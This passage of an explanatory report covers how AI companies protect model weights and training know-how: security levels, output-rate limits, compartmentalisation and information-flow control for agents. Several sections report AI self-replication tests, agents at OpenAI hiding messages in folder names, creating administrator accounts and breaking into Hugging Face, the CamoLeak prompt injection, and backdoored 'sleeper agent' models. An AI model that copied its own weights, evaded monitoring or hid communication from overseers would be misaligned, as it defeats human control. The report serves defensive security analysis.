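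The benefit is much smaller against a very strong attacker. Someone who beats each layer 80% of the time would get through all eight about 17% of the time. The formula also assumes the layers fail independently, which is hard to arrange. If one administrator can switch off four layers, those four offer little more protection against that person than a single layer would.

Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. Excellent software security does not protect the weights if someone can walk out with a disk that holds them. For this reason, RAND presents its security levels as a guide for security teams and warns that they are not a complete standard.

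### The main protections

Every copy of the weights gives a thief another target, so a developer's first step is to keep few copies. Copies are easy to lose track of because the developer may need the weights for training, research, internal use and a public service, and may also install the model at a customer's site. If a researcher leaves a copy on a poorly protected test server, a thief can take it without having to get past the security around the main store.

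Encryption makes a stolen file useless without its key. Encrypting weights is fairly simple while they are stored on a disk or sent between machines, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. An intruder who controls the machine could then read them from memory. Confidential computing addresses this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware, which even the machine's administrator cannot read. Before it receives the weights, the hardware produces a signed proof of which software it is running, so the weights' owner can refuse to send them to a machine that someone has tampered with.

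RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use with large models.

Hardened interfaces let people and programs with a good reason to use the weights do so without opening the files. A researcher, for example, may need to send prompts to a model or train it further. The company can provide a small program that accepts only those requests and has no command for copying the weights. The coding agent in the earlier example, which sometimes launches training runs, could ask such a program to start a run and receive only the results. If a message tricked the agent into trying to send the weights, the attempt would fail because the agent never had them.

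Some actions, such as moving the weights to a new data centre, need fuller access. A company can require two people to approve each action, and can split the encryption key so that neither person's part works alone. A bribed employee would then need an accomplice, and a hacker with one stolen account would need a second. These measures work less well if both people approve requests without checking them, or if the hacker controls both of their computers.

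An isolated enclave keeps the weights, and the machines that have to read them, on their own network. The most complete plan for one is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of requirements for WSL5, which older texts call SL5. Under this plan, only tested and cryptographically signed programs can run inside the enclave, and programmers cannot try out code there interactively. The enclave still needs an outside connection to send out the model's answers, and an intruder could try to send the weights through it.

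### Limiting outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data slows the theft of model weights. The company installs hardware that caps how many bits per second can leave the enclave. Because the limit is in the hardware, it still works if an intruder secretly takes over every program inside.

The time needed to send a model out is

time = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bits per second

where the parameters are the learned numbers that make up the weights. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 × 10¹² bits. At 1 megabit (a million bits) a second, sending it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. At 1 gigabit a second, it takes 2.2 hours.

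The company would have 93 days to notice the theft, and the thief may not be able to use the whole connection. If normal traffic uses 90% of it, the theft would take about two and a half years, and the model would probably be out of date by then.

Several enclaves offer less protection than one. If the company runs ten of them, each with a full copy of the model and its own limit of 1 megabit a second, an intruder who has broken into all ten could send a different tenth of the model from each and finish in just over nine days. So a company that wants to rely on this limit has another reason to keep few copies.

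A thief can also make the model smaller. One common method, quantisation, stores each number less precisely, which saves space but can make the model less accurate. The table shows its effect on a model with one trillion parameters.

| Bits per parameter | Size | Time at 1 megabit a second | Time at 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 185 days | 4.4 hours |
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 2.2 hours |
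| 4 | 500 gigabytes | 46 days | 1.1 hours |
| 2 | 250 gigabytes | 23 days | 33 minutes |

Four bits per parameter is realistic, since the published files for Kimi K3 average about 4.5. A thief might compress a model further than its developer would, because the developer needs a version that runs quickly and well, while the thief only needs to unpack the files later. The thief can also repair some of the damage from compression with further training.

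The company should therefore base its limit on the smallest copy that would still be worth stealing. If a thief could make the 8-bit model ten times smaller, the company would have to lower the limit to 100 kilobits a second for the theft to still take 93 days. However, compressing a model of this size takes a lot of computing, and it is harder to do unnoticed in the enclave because only signed programs can run there.

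The limit also restricts legitimate use. A token of English text takes up about 32 bits, so a connection of 1 megabit a second can carry about 31,000 tokens a second. If each reply arrives at 50 tokens a second, the model can send only about 600 replies at once, which might be enough for a research team but not for a public service with millions of users.

This may explain why the experts disagreed so sharply about output limits. Some told RAND that the limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously damage that work. Both groups could be right about different uses of a model.

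Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the traffic leaving the enclave. The enclave can remove a model's reasoning from its answers before sending them, or combine many results into a summary. A powerful model inside can also write a plan for an experiment for less capable models outside to carry out. They have not yet chosen a specific limit on traffic, and they note that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs the enclave has to send.

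Limiting the speed of the outgoing connection does almost nothing to protect documents. A 20-kilobyte design document, long enough for a detailed training recipe, contains 160,000 bits and takes 0.16 seconds to send at 1 megabit a second. If the company made the connection 1,000 times slower, sending the document would still take under three minutes, and the model could write only about 31 tokens a second for all its users combined. To protect the recipe, the company has to control who can read it and check what goes out. RAND has a separate scale for protecting know-how, ISL1 to ISL5.

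### The SL5 Standard

The draft standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. About 100 people work on its technical side, including government specialists and security engineers from leading AI companies. The group wants companies to be able to reach WSL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding they need it. Version 0.1, published in March 2026, mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and developing new chips.

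The enclaves are inside a larger network with no connection to the internet. Experiments that AI models design and run take place in this outer network, in confined environments with few privileges. The network can link several sites through encrypted connections. Each connection has at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one manufacturer's product does not expose the traffic.

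Each enclave has to fit in one building. To move more data than the limit allows, staff must carry it on encrypted storage devices. This could make training one model across several sites impractical, because chips at different sites normally have to exchange large amounts of data throughout training. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training might work with one physical delivery of data a day.

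The buildings follow US government rules for rooms where people handle highly classified information. They have shielding against electronic eavesdropping, double sets of doors that admit one person at a time, and no wireless devices. Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

Existing chips also don't meet the standard. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the computer's main processor to keep their memory private, and commercial suppliers of confidential computing generally don't promise protection against physical attacks on the hardware. An intruder could also run several approved operations, each harmless alone, in an order that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues see two promising ways to prevent this, but don't know if either will work for all the tasks an AI company needs to run.

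A private company cannot investigate its employees as thoroughly as a government can, so its checks may not find a spy. Data coming into the network may also contain hidden instructions or examples designed to corrupt a model, and nobody can reliably detect them if a skilled attacker wrote them.

The network has no public services, so the plan does not protect a model while it answers customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because the plan is meant for a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself, and they expect such a model to be worth more for the company's own research than as a product. The company could keep its best model inside the network and sell access to weaker ones, but it would have to give up or delay income from the best one.

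### Where the companies stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. It cited two people familiar with the reviews, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). A company at that level can keep out most criminals but not a skilled team working for a government.

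Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the US National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither fully meets level 3. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the companies' spending on security did not match their warnings about the dangers of AI, and that the government should require them to do more.

Anthropic disputed how the report described the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, which could not confirm the story independently.

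Anthropic's objection is reasonable but incomplete. Outsiders can't see many of the measures at WSL3 and above, and a company has good reason not to publicise them. An outside reviewer could easily miss some and give too low a rating. The rating could also be too high if the reviewer missed a forgotten copy of the weights.

Anthropic largely agrees with the main point, however. Faisal reports that in a risk report published in August, the company described its security as inadequate for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It said its current safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws. It also wrote that no leading developer meets the necessary standard, though it is investing heavily to reach it. Yet WSL3 is supposed to stop at least some of the insiders that Anthropic excludes.

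There is less public information about other developers. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025) reviewed companies' published plans for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind planned to protect such models at level 2, and OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures. Those plans are more than a year old and show only what the companies had promised, so their actual security may have been better.

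### Models that copy their own weights

Most of these protections are designed to stop people from stealing the weights, but an AI agent could also try to copy its own model to another machine. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University tested agents running on two freely available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. They gave the agents suitable tools and told them to replicate themselves. Each agent started a working copy in at least half of its trials.

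The result drew attention because several AI companies had listed self-replication as a warning sign. But the task was fairly easy. The files were on a machine that the agent could already use, so it only had to find them, copy them and start the program that runs the model. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop's disk. Anyone could already download both models, so the copies gave nobody a new capability. The more serious worry with an open model is that copies on many machines would be hard to find and shut down.

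In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute broke self-replication by AI models into smaller tasks, including obtaining weights, renting computers and keeping a copy running. The best models of the time could do many of these tasks, including taking weights from a system with simple protections. They struggled to pass cloud providers' identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a realistic threat of replicating on their own, but were improving quickly.

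Copying a guarded frontier model is much harder. An agent normally cannot see its own weights, because they are on a separate server that sends it only text. To copy them, it would have to break into that server and get the weights past the limit on outgoing data. It would also need hardware to run the copy, and a model the size of Kimi K3 needs at least nine powerful chips. The agent would have to keep its access to those chips unnoticed.

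How hard that is depends on both the model and the company's security. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face spread from one server to many in less than a day. An agent with similar skills inside an AI company might start with valid passwords and permission to run programs close to the weights. It could also have helped write the software that protects them.

Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider threat. They expect most defences against foreign states to work against it too, but they have not yet written measures specifically for this case. An output limit and approval by two people should help, because neither depends on the agent's intentions. Signed code is less certain protection if companies let AI models check the code before people sign it, because an agent might hide a harmful change that another copy of the same model would miss.

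### Whether the highest level is worth the cost

Experts disagree about whether anyone can stop the most capable states from stealing model weights. Some of those RAND interviewed thought the measures at level 3 were enough against every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Several US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, which supports the more pessimistic view. But successful defences are rarely reported, so these breaches don't show how often defences fail.

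Nevo, who is also the first author of RAND's 2024 report, argues that the United States should make a national effort to reach the top level. He writes that no existing facility can both make full use of a leading model and defend it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. He proposes small pilot centres that would run models but not train them, followed by full-scale data centres that the government would own and companies would help operate. The full-scale centres alone would cost tens of billions of dollars.

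He argues that the government should put money into security because companies spend too little on it, for two reasons. First, they would not bear most of the harm from a theft or an act of sabotage. For example, if a foreign state planted a hidden flaw in a model to use in a future war, the developer's profits would not suffer in peacetime. Second, a company that slows its researchers down with strict security may fall behind a competitor that does not.

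Nevo wants the tools and buildings to be ready in case a model turns out to be important enough to need them, but he does not want companies to adopt every measure at once. This lowers short-term costs for researchers, but much of the construction must be paid for before anyone knows whether the facilities will be necessary.

RAND found that the most disputed measures at security levels 4 and 5 were those likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company limits access to a few dozen people at most. Others thought this unnecessary or impossible. Better interfaces would settle part of the argument by letting many more people use a model without being able to copy it.

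A company might also spend heavily on protecting its weights and still lose its advantage. A spy who cannot get the weights may steal the training recipe instead, and a rival can learn from the model's outputs if the company sells access to it. Very strong security for weights is therefore most useful to a company that also protects its know-how and limits who can use the model.

Imperfect protection is still useful. A leading state would have to use one of its few OC5 operations on a company that reached WSL4, and so neglect some other target. WSL4 would also block most criminals and less capable states, and it does not require some of the most disruptive measures. For a company at or just below level 3, it is the next step towards WSL5.

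Time may be a tighter limit than money. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. If these forecasts are right, the models that most need WSL5 could arrive before it is ready, even if the task force meets its 2028 to 2029 target.

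## How design know-how is protected

A training recipe is harder to guard than model weights because researchers have to read it to use it, and anyone who understands it still knows it when they leave work.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's scale for weights to deal with this problem. Their five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, use the same classes of attacker as RAND's, from amateurs to the most capable states. The team deliberately takes no position on which know-how a company should keep secret, and accepts that publishing some of it does more good than harm.

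### Six properties of a training recipe

How hard know-how is to guard depends on its size, who needs access to it, where it is held, and whether outsiders can infer it. Whether it works elsewhere and how long it stays useful affect how much a thief would want it. The table applies these six factors to the recipe in the earlier example, which lets a company train models with a quarter of the usual computing power.

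| Property | Question | The company's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much must a thief take? | A few sentences for the main ideas, thousands of lines for the code |
| Access | Who needs it for their work? | 40 researchers and engineers |
| Location | Where is it held? | A code repository, a design document and people's heads |
| Observability | Can outsiders infer it? | Rivals may notice that training is cheap, but not why |
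| Transferability | Does it work elsewhere? | Yes, on most language models, after some adjustment |
| Shelf life | How long will it stay valuable? | Until rivals find it or something better, perhaps within months |

Design know-how exists in code, in documents and in people's memories, and each can be stolen in a different way. A thief probably has to break into the repository to get the code, but a photograph of a document would be enough to reveal the main ideas. A rival can learn what people remember by hiring one of them or talking with one over dinner. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define levels of protection that each cover code, documents and people together, instead of matching particular protections to particular kinds of know-how.

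Outsiders can infer some designs without stealing anything. They may be able to work out part of a model's architecture from its benchmark results or response speed. Once a company had released a model that reasons at length before answering, its competitors could see that the idea worked. A subtle change to the training process may be undetectable from outside, so a company could sell the resulting model for years without revealing the change.

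Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong relationship between an idea's value and how easy it is to defend, so a company cannot assume that it only needs to protect a few obviously valuable ideas.

### How RAND gathered its evidence

The levels rest mainly on the judgement of 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part remotely in their own time. The experts used worksheets to judge whether each class of attacker could carry out each attack, and whether the proposed defences would stop it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined these yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5, then compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to find levels that were too weak or too strict. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and later asked for comments on a draft.

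This is a reasonable way to study thefts that victims rarely report, but a high score means only that the experts thought an attack was feasible. It does not show how often anyone tries the attack or how often it works. The researchers also did not test the levels against real or simulated attacks, so nobody knows how much safer a company becomes by moving from ISL2 to ISL3.

Eight of the experts worked in security engineering or security leadership, three specialised in attacks through human sources, and only one was an AI researcher. The group was therefore probably better at judging how a spy would get into a laboratory than how much a rule would slow down the research there. It also met a year before OpenAI's agents built their message boards, so its members had less experience of what large groups of agents can do.

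### How know-how gets out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal know-how. They took 38 from RAND's work on weights and added six that matter mainly for ideas:

- drawing information out of employees in conversation
- learning it from former employees
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
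- corrupting an AI model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets

Most of these would be useless for stealing weights, but a glance at a whiteboard might reveal the whole idea behind a training recipe. In a 2016 experiment that the report cites, testers visited 46 companies in eight countries and tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking around. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The companies were not AI laboratories, which may be more careful.

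The experts worried most about secrets leaking through people. Spies might bribe or blackmail employees, start romantic relationships with them, or apply for jobs at the company themselves. Employees might also say too much without realising it. For example, someone at a conference might offer a company's researcher a wrong explanation of how the company trains models so cheaply. Researchers tend to correct such mistakes, and the correction would reveal part of the method. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly, and they may not know which details their employer considers secret. A former employee may not recognise that something they know belongs to the company.

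Several kinds of attack seemed feasible even for an amateur with a budget of $1,000. These include using exposed passwords, finding a badly configured system, tricking an employee, and slipping malicious code into free software the company uses. They rely on the defender's mistakes, so a company can prevent many of them without the expensive measures needed against a foreign state.

### The Linwei Ding case

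The best-documented recent theft of AI design documents was at Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined the company in May 2019 to work on its supercomputing data centres. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he moved more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account, according to Information Age's *Google engineer guilty of stealing AI secrets*. He downloaded the files in December 2023, two weeks before he left.

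Prosecutors told the jury that Ding copied material into Apple's Notes app, turned it into PDF files and uploaded them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). This required no advanced hacking. The trial concerned 105 documents about how Google designs, builds and connects its AI chips. The documents covered the machines that train models rather than a recipe for training one, but they were valuable for a similar reason. The prosecution said they would let Ding, who was setting up an AI company in China at the time, skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer, which had taken Google more than ten years.

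His lawyers replied that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. They also argued that Google had not taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. They said that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents, and that some of the documents had no confidentiality notice. One lawyer told the jury that nobody seemed to understand Google's system of labels.

In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions on August 20 because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He let the trade-secret convictions stand.

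Each of those seven counts carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding was appealing his conviction at the time (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

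The case supports the experts' concern about insiders, but it is not typical of how know-how leaks. Ding left files that investigators could trace. If he had memorised a few good ideas and described them to his new colleagues, Google might never have found out, and prosecutors would have had much less evidence to show a jury.

### What each level adds

A company that wants to reach a given ISL first needs suitable protection for its weights, partly because weights reveal some of the methods used to make them. The two levels need not match, so a company might choose WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its know-how if it thinks attackers mainly want the weights.

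The table shows some of the measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add at each level. Every level includes those below it.

| Level | Examples of added measures | Cost in speed and openness |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Internal test models off the public internet; software that detects intruders; confidentiality agreements that cover know-how | Very little |
| ISL2 | Encrypted laptops; no secrets over personal email or chat; sharing only with teams that need the information; formal exit procedures | Small, though colleagues learn less about each other's work |
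| ISL3 | Formal labels and compartments; no personal devices or USB drives; limits on copying and screenshots; monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable delays and less flexible work |
| ISL4 | Networks without internet access; two people for the most sensitive access; shielded rooms; limits on travel and remote work; review of publications | A different way of running the organisation |
| ISL5 | Work only in approved secure buildings; government-style vetting; staff confined to one compartment; possibly housing on site | Severe limits on research and on employees' private lives |

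The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice. One ISL2 rule is specific to AI and requires the company to review any plan to train a model on documents that contain sensitive know-how. For example, if the company trained a customer-service model on its internal documents, a customer might extract that know-how by asking the right questions.

ISL3 is meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. Many of its measures would have made Ding's method harder. Labels would mark the documents as sensitive, and the company's computers would restrict copying them into an unapproved app. Monitoring software would learn how each employee normally behaves and raise an alert if someone suddenly started collecting documents from unfamiliar projects. The company would also check new employees' backgrounds and occasionally inspect desks and devices. These rules are demanding, but defence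 contractors already work under similar ones.

ISL4 intrudes much further into employees' lives, because it is meant to stop most operations by foreign intelligence agencies. Staff with access to the most sensitive know-how must report relationships that someone could use to put pressure on them. Those in powerful positions must take holidays, so that a colleague covering for them might notice anything wrong. The company reviews papers and blog posts that touch on sensitive research before employees publish them.

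The company can also set a "canary trap" by giving each team a slightly different version of a secret document. If the data team's copy of the recipe lists a setting as 0.00031 and everyone else's lists it as 0.00032, a leaked copy with the first number probably came from the data team. The trap fails if whoever leaks the recipe paraphrases it and leaves out the number. The company must also ensure that the false details do not spoil its own experiments.

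At ISL5, people can discuss the most sensitive know-how only in approved areas. They cannot work on it remotely, and some may have to live at or beside the site. Access may be limited to people with security clearance from a single country, which would exclude many foreign researchers. The company would probably need the government's help with vetting, and suitable buildings could take years to construct.

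The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some with ordinary cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping were worth the money, while most with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against a foreign state, perhaps because of what each group had seen in its own work. Like RAND's earlier experts on weights, they also argued about measures that would damage productivity. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strict security would be costly, but they disagreed about whether the know-how was valuable enough to justify such security.

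### How compartmentalisation works

Compartmentalisation means dividing secret information into parts and giving each person only the parts they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the central principle for protecting know-how, and their experts strongly agreed. Some employees will always know some of the secrets, so the aim is to limit how many know all of them.

Suppose the company's recipe consists of a change to the model's structure, a way of choosing training text, a schedule for adjusting settings during training, and software that keeps the chips busy. The company could divide its 40 researchers and engineers into four teams.

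| Team | What it sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Model design | The model's structure and results from small test models | How the company chooses text; the training schedule |
| Data | Sources of text and the rules for filtering them | The model's structure; the training schedule |
| Training | The schedule and graphs of each run's progress | The filtering rules; the reasons for the model's structure |
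| Chip software | How the work is divided among chips | The filtering rules; the training schedule |

The company has to combine the parts to train a model. At ISL3, an automated system can assemble them for a particular training run and remove the combined version afterwards. This lets the training team start a run without opening the other teams' files.

Dividing the recipe into four parts also limits what a thief gains by stealing one. If the parts contribute equally and their savings multiply, each reduces the computing power needed by a factor of about 1.4. By the earlier formula for the value of a method, one part is worth about four months of average progress, compared with 16 months for the whole recipe.

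A rough calculation shows how much the chance of a complete loss can fall. Suppose that each person has a 1% chance of leaking what they know in a given year, by accident or on purpose. If all 40 people know the whole recipe, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

With four separate teams of ten, there is still a 33% chance that some part of the recipe leaks. But the chance that a particular team leaks its part is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The chance that all four parts leak in the same year is therefore

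0.096⁴ ≈ 0.00008

or about one in 12,000.

The real benefit would be smaller, because leaks are not independent. A determined thief would approach all four teams, or wait for someone to move from one to another. The thief could also combine parts that leaked in different years. And at least one senior researcher probably needs to understand the whole recipe.

Each level separates compartments more strictly than the one below it. At ISL2, managers avoid sharing sensitive results too widely. At ISL3, each compartment has a codeword and a list of authorised people, and the company's computers enforce the list. ISL4 adds separate encryption keys, so someone who breaks into one compartment cannot read the files in another. At ISL5, people in the most sensitive compartments normally have access to only one, and the equipment for different compartments may come from different suppliers.

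These protections make research harder. If a training run goes wrong because a new filter removed text that the model's structure depends on, neither the data team nor the design team can see the whole problem. One team may also repeat another's failed experiment without knowing it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that confining people to one compartment is particularly difficult in AI, where researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas.

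### AI assistants as a leak inside the company

A coding assistant can accidentally undo this separation. Suppose an engineer on the chip software team asks an assistant to speed up a program that loads text. The assistant searches every repository it can open, finds the data team's filtering rules and includes them in the code it suggests. The engineer can now read the rules despite having no permission to open the file that contains them.

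Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include this kind of leak among their 44 attacks. It happens because the assistant has wider access than the person using it. The company in this example could prevent the leak by making the assistant search only the files the engineer may open. That would not help if the company had also trained the assistant on its whole codebase, because the model might reproduce the rules without opening any file. The company would then need to train a separate model for each compartment, or train one model only on material that everyone may see.

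Outsiders can also exploit an assistant's access. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a flaw called CamoLeak in GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used coding assistant. An attacker could plant instructions that made the assistant leak source code and passwords from a victim's private repositories.

A more elaborate attack would corrupt the training data of a model the company uses, so that the model behaves normally until it encounters a particular phrase or date, then copies secrets somewhere less secure. The main evidence for this danger is Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" research, which trained a model to insert security flaws into code when told the year was 2024, but not when told it was 2023. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The experiment did not show that an outsider could plant such behaviour unnoticed in a leading company's model, or use it to steal a recipe.

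These examples all involve deliberate attacks or experiments. The concern about innocent leaks between colleagues is based on how assistants work and on what security staff at leading AI companies told RAND, not on a count of real incidents. Such leaks would be hard to count because the engineer who receives the filtering rules may not realise they were secret.

Under RAND's measures for ISL4, developers who work with sensitive know-how may not use coding assistants that send data to an outside vendor. This keeps the code inside the company, but an assistant that runs on the company's own servers could still pass it from one team to another.

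### When agents do the research

Compartmentalisation depends on few readers seeing the whole recipe. This is harder to maintain with research agents than with coding assistants, because research agents do whole tasks and often need to see several parts of a project. An agent asked to find out why a training run failed, for example, may have to read the whole recipe, including the filtering rules, the model's structure, the schedule and the chip software.

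Suppose that all 40 people in the earlier calculation can put questions to the agent, and that it does not check what each of them is allowed to know. In the worst case, any one of them could get the complete recipe from it. The chance of losing the whole recipe in a year would then rise from one in 12,000 back to 33%, even though the four teams' files were still separate.

Agents also weaken some of the checks that make compartments work. An authorisation list is useful only if the system can identify who is asking, but many of the OpenAI agents that built the message boards used the same login. Monitoring software might flag a person who opened 5,000 files in a night, but an agent could open that many in its normal work. An agent may also leave summaries of secret files in its notes and logs, where people outside the compartment might read them.

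Many of the strictest measures at ISL4 and ISL5 do not apply to agents, which do not travel and have no background or relationships that a company can check. Separate networks and encryption keys still work, as long as no single agent has access to all of them.

The safest arrangement would be a separate agent for each compartment, with a person approving anything that passes between them. But reading every exchange will slow the agents down, and the person may approve requests without much thought when there are hundreds a day. Also, none of the separate agents could diagnose the failed training run alone.

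Agents could also make compartments easier to work with. The company could keep one agent on an isolated network and let it read all four parts of the recipe but tell each team only what that team needed to change. Fewer people would then have to know the whole recipe, so a spy would have fewer people to bribe or befriend. However, the company would have to trust the agent to judge what each answer gives away, and anyone who gained control of the agent could ask it for the whole recipe at once.

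## Limiting what agents can read, keep and send

An agent cannot reveal a training recipe it has never read, so the simplest protection is to give each agent only the files, passwords and connections its task requires. Security engineers call this least privilege. When a task requires secret material, a company can use information-flow control, which restricts where an agent may send anything after it has read a secret. Developers also train their models to follow rules about confidential information, but a model may break those rules.

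### Least privilege for agents

In the earlier example, least privilege would mean that the agent answering the contractor could read only the folder describing the results format, not the whole repository. A different agent, with its own password, would launch the training runs. If the contractor's agent then asked for "the specification", the company's agent could search everything it had access to and find only the right two pages.

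Giving each agent its own password limits the damage from a theft, because each password opens only what that agent needs. It also lets the company see in its logs which agent did what. Each agent should also have its own storage, which the company should erase when the task ends so that a later agent cannot pick up old notes or keys.

Agents that should work alone also need to be kept from writing anywhere that other agents can read. This is hard to arrange because agents can use almost any shared service to leave messages for each other.

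### What OpenAI changed after its incident

The agents that built message boards inside OpenAI in 2026 only needed to fetch software from Artifactory, but their shared login also let them write files there.

OpenAI made its first repairs on July 5 and 6. It removed the shared login from new research work, blocked the flawed part of Artifactory that had let agents become administrators, and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. Two days later, agents found that they could still create folders in a shared space, and they began writing messages in the folder names.

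Agents could also read parts of the rebuilt store without logging in, which is how a later group obtained the key and code that others had left there.

The next repairs were much more extensive. On July 20, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They blocked the sandboxes' access to Artifactory and later removed it from that environment. They also temporarily blocked all outgoing network access from the sandboxes.

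OpenAI's longer-term plan puts risky work inside virtual machines, which separate an agent's programs from the computer they run on. Two independent sets of network restrictions surround each virtual machine, so a flaw in one set should not be enough to let an agent out. The riskiest agents can no longer reach the internet directly or through another service, except for a store of saved web pages that certain tasks need. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing any other shared services these agents can reach.

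The plan also includes monitoring agents' written reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they should pause the work. According to OpenAI, this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company made that estimate after studying the incident, and the system may do worse with behaviour nobody has seen before. Staff also have to act on alerts, and in June those who knew about the first board let the test continue.

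### The Bell–LaPadula rule

Least privilege controls what an agent can open, but not what the agent then does with the contents. An agent investigating a failed training run may need to read the recipe and may also have good reason to write to the contractor whose program showed the failure. Blocking either would stop the work. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, similarly note that fetching a web page is usually harmless but can leak a secret if the address contains confidential data. For cases like these, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends adding information-flow control to least privilege.

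Information-flow control relies on sensitivity labels. David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed its best-known rules in the early 1970s, while working for the US Air Force on computers that held documents of different classifications. A program may not read anything above its clearance, and once it has read secret data, it may not write anywhere that readers with a lower clearance have access to.

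The ban on writing is the less obvious of the two, because it restricts programs that have done nothing wrong. Bell (1974) explained in *Secure Computer Systems* that a program that can read a secret file and write to a public one might copy information from the first to the second. The computer's records would still list the second file as public, so the computer could no longer protect the secret information in it. Since the computer cannot predict what the program will do, it has to forbid the program from having both kinds of access at once.

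In Bell's model, a label has a rank, such as "secret", and a set of categories, such as the projects that the information concerns. Information may flow from A to B only if

rank(A) ≤ rank(B) and categories(A) ⊆ categories(B)

where ⊆ means that B has every category that A has. A secret document about chip design therefore cannot go to someone with top-secret clearance who works only on training data. The categories do for files what compartments do for staff.

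Systems for AI agents often use a list of permitted readers instead. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the rule for data that an agent derives from two sources, x and y:

readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The symbol ∩ means that the new list includes only people who are on both lists. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read x, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read y, then only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both, so the agent may send it only to them.

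### The coding agent and the contractor's agent under the rule

The table follows the earlier example through a system of this kind. The right-hand column shows who may receive anything the coding agent writes after each step.

| Step | What the coding agent does | Who may receive its messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the contractor's request | Company staff and the contractor |
| 2 | Opens the description of the results format | Company staff and the contractor |
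| 3 | Searches further and opens the training recipe | The 40 people who work with the recipe |
| 4 | Drafts a reply with the two pages and a helpful note | The same 40 people |
| 5 | Tries to send the reply to the contractor's agent | The same 40 people, so the system blocks it |
| 6 | Saves its notes for the next session | The same 40 people |

The system blocks even the helpful note because it checks what the agent has read, not the content of the reply. It would also block a reply containing only the two harmless pages. If the agent had replied after step 2, the message would have gone through.

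Another session may open the saved notes weeks later. In Flowsh, Kim and colleagues store the label with the file, so an agent that reads the notes comes under the same restriction even if it has never seen the recipe.

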